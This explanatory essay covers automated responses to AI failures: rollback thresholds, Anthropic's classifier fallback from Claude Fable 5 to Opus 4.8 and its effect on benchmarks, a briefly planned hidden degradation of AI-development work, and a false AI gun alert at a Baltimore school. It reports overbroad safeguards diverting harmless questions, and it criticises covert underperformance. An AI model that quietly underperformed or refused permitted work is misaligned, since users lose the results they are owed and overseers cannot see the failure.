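Some problems do too much harm in the time it takes a person to respond. Software can withhold an answer, send the request to another model, return to an earlier version of the system (a rollback), or stop the system completely. Each of these also has a cost if the alert is false. Suppose D is the damage that acting immediately would prevent if the alert is real, and C is the cost of acting on a false one. Automatic action is worthwhile on average if

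alert precision > C / (C + D)

Suppose an update raises the support assistant's error rate by 15 percentage points. At 2,000 answers a day, that is 12.5 extra errors an hour, which cost 500 dollars an hour at 40 dollars each. At night, an engineer needs two hours to respond, so D is 1,000 dollars. If an unnecessary rollback costs 200 dollars, automatic rollback makes sense when more than 17% of alerts are real. During the day, an engineer might respond in ten minutes, so D is only 83 dollars and more than 71% of alerts would have to be real. The company could therefore reasonably let software roll back updates at night and leave the decision to a person during the day.

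A rollback helps only if the new version caused the problem. It would not fix the assistant's outdated refund document or a change in a provider's model. It can also be slow. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return to the earlier GPT-4o after the sycophantic update. Automatic retraining is riskier. Faust and colleagues point out that after a change of laboratory code, a model that retrained itself might attach a false meaning to the missing tests.

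Withholding one answer is easier to reverse than stopping a whole service, so an operator can withhold answers based on less precise alerts. Passing the request to a weaker model is even less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer.

### The automatic fallback in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used that last option when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers flagged requests related to dangerous work in areas such as hacking and biology, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead. Fable 5 shares the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, so the company made the classifiers strict. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" initially triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

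Anthropic explained in August that a narrower biology classifier would have required more research and delayed the model's release, so it chose a very broad one and refined it later. The resulting false alarms mainly affected users with harmless questions about biology.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is the weighted average of the other two, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Diverted tasks were about five percentage points less likely to succeed, although they may also have been harder.

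On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A capable older model would not do that badly, so the lower score probably counts diverted questions as wrong. If so, the safeguards intervened on about 40% of the questions. That 40% is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary use, because few customers ask so many advanced science questions. Any such rate also goes out of date quickly. According to seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, and the question about protein soon got a normal answer.

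Anthropic initially planned to make Fable 5 less effective for some work on developing AI models, without telling the user or switching models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's list of methods, which included changing the prompt and altering the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company withdrew the hidden limits within about a day, after strong criticism from researchers and developers. Besides reducing trust, hidden limits prevent users from reporting false alarms, because users don't know that a safeguard has intervened. They may blame their own work for the poor result. A company that monitors the model's quality would see a decline with no visible cause.

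### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A false alarm can also do harm after someone has recognised it. In October 2025, an AI system that searches school camera footage for guns flagged a Baltimore County high school student holding a bag of Doritos after football practice. School officials reviewed the footage, saw no gun and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but the police still came, according to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*.

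In a letter to families at the time, the principal said she had reported the matter to the school's police officer, who had called for support. The cancellation therefore did not stop everyone the alert had reached. Maryland's inspector general for education later investigated and, according to Bureau of AI, did not find the system biased. The investigation did find a failure in how the school delegated authority, and the principal had apparently never received training on the tool.

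Four students sued on 17 November 2026. They allege that at least six patrol cars arrived, that some officers had their guns drawn, and that police handcuffed and searched them without saying why. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) reports that the defendants include the school system, the county and Omnilert, the maker of the weapons detection system.

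The human review worked as intended and corrected the software's mistake in two minutes. A more accurate detector would make such mistakes rarer, but guns in schools are so uncommon that most alerts would probably still be false. The school also needed a rule about who may call the police before the review is finished, and a way to send the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert. If the gun is real, people could die during a two-minute wait, so a school might still decide to call the police immediately. It would then need a way to tell officers on their way at once if the alarm proved false.
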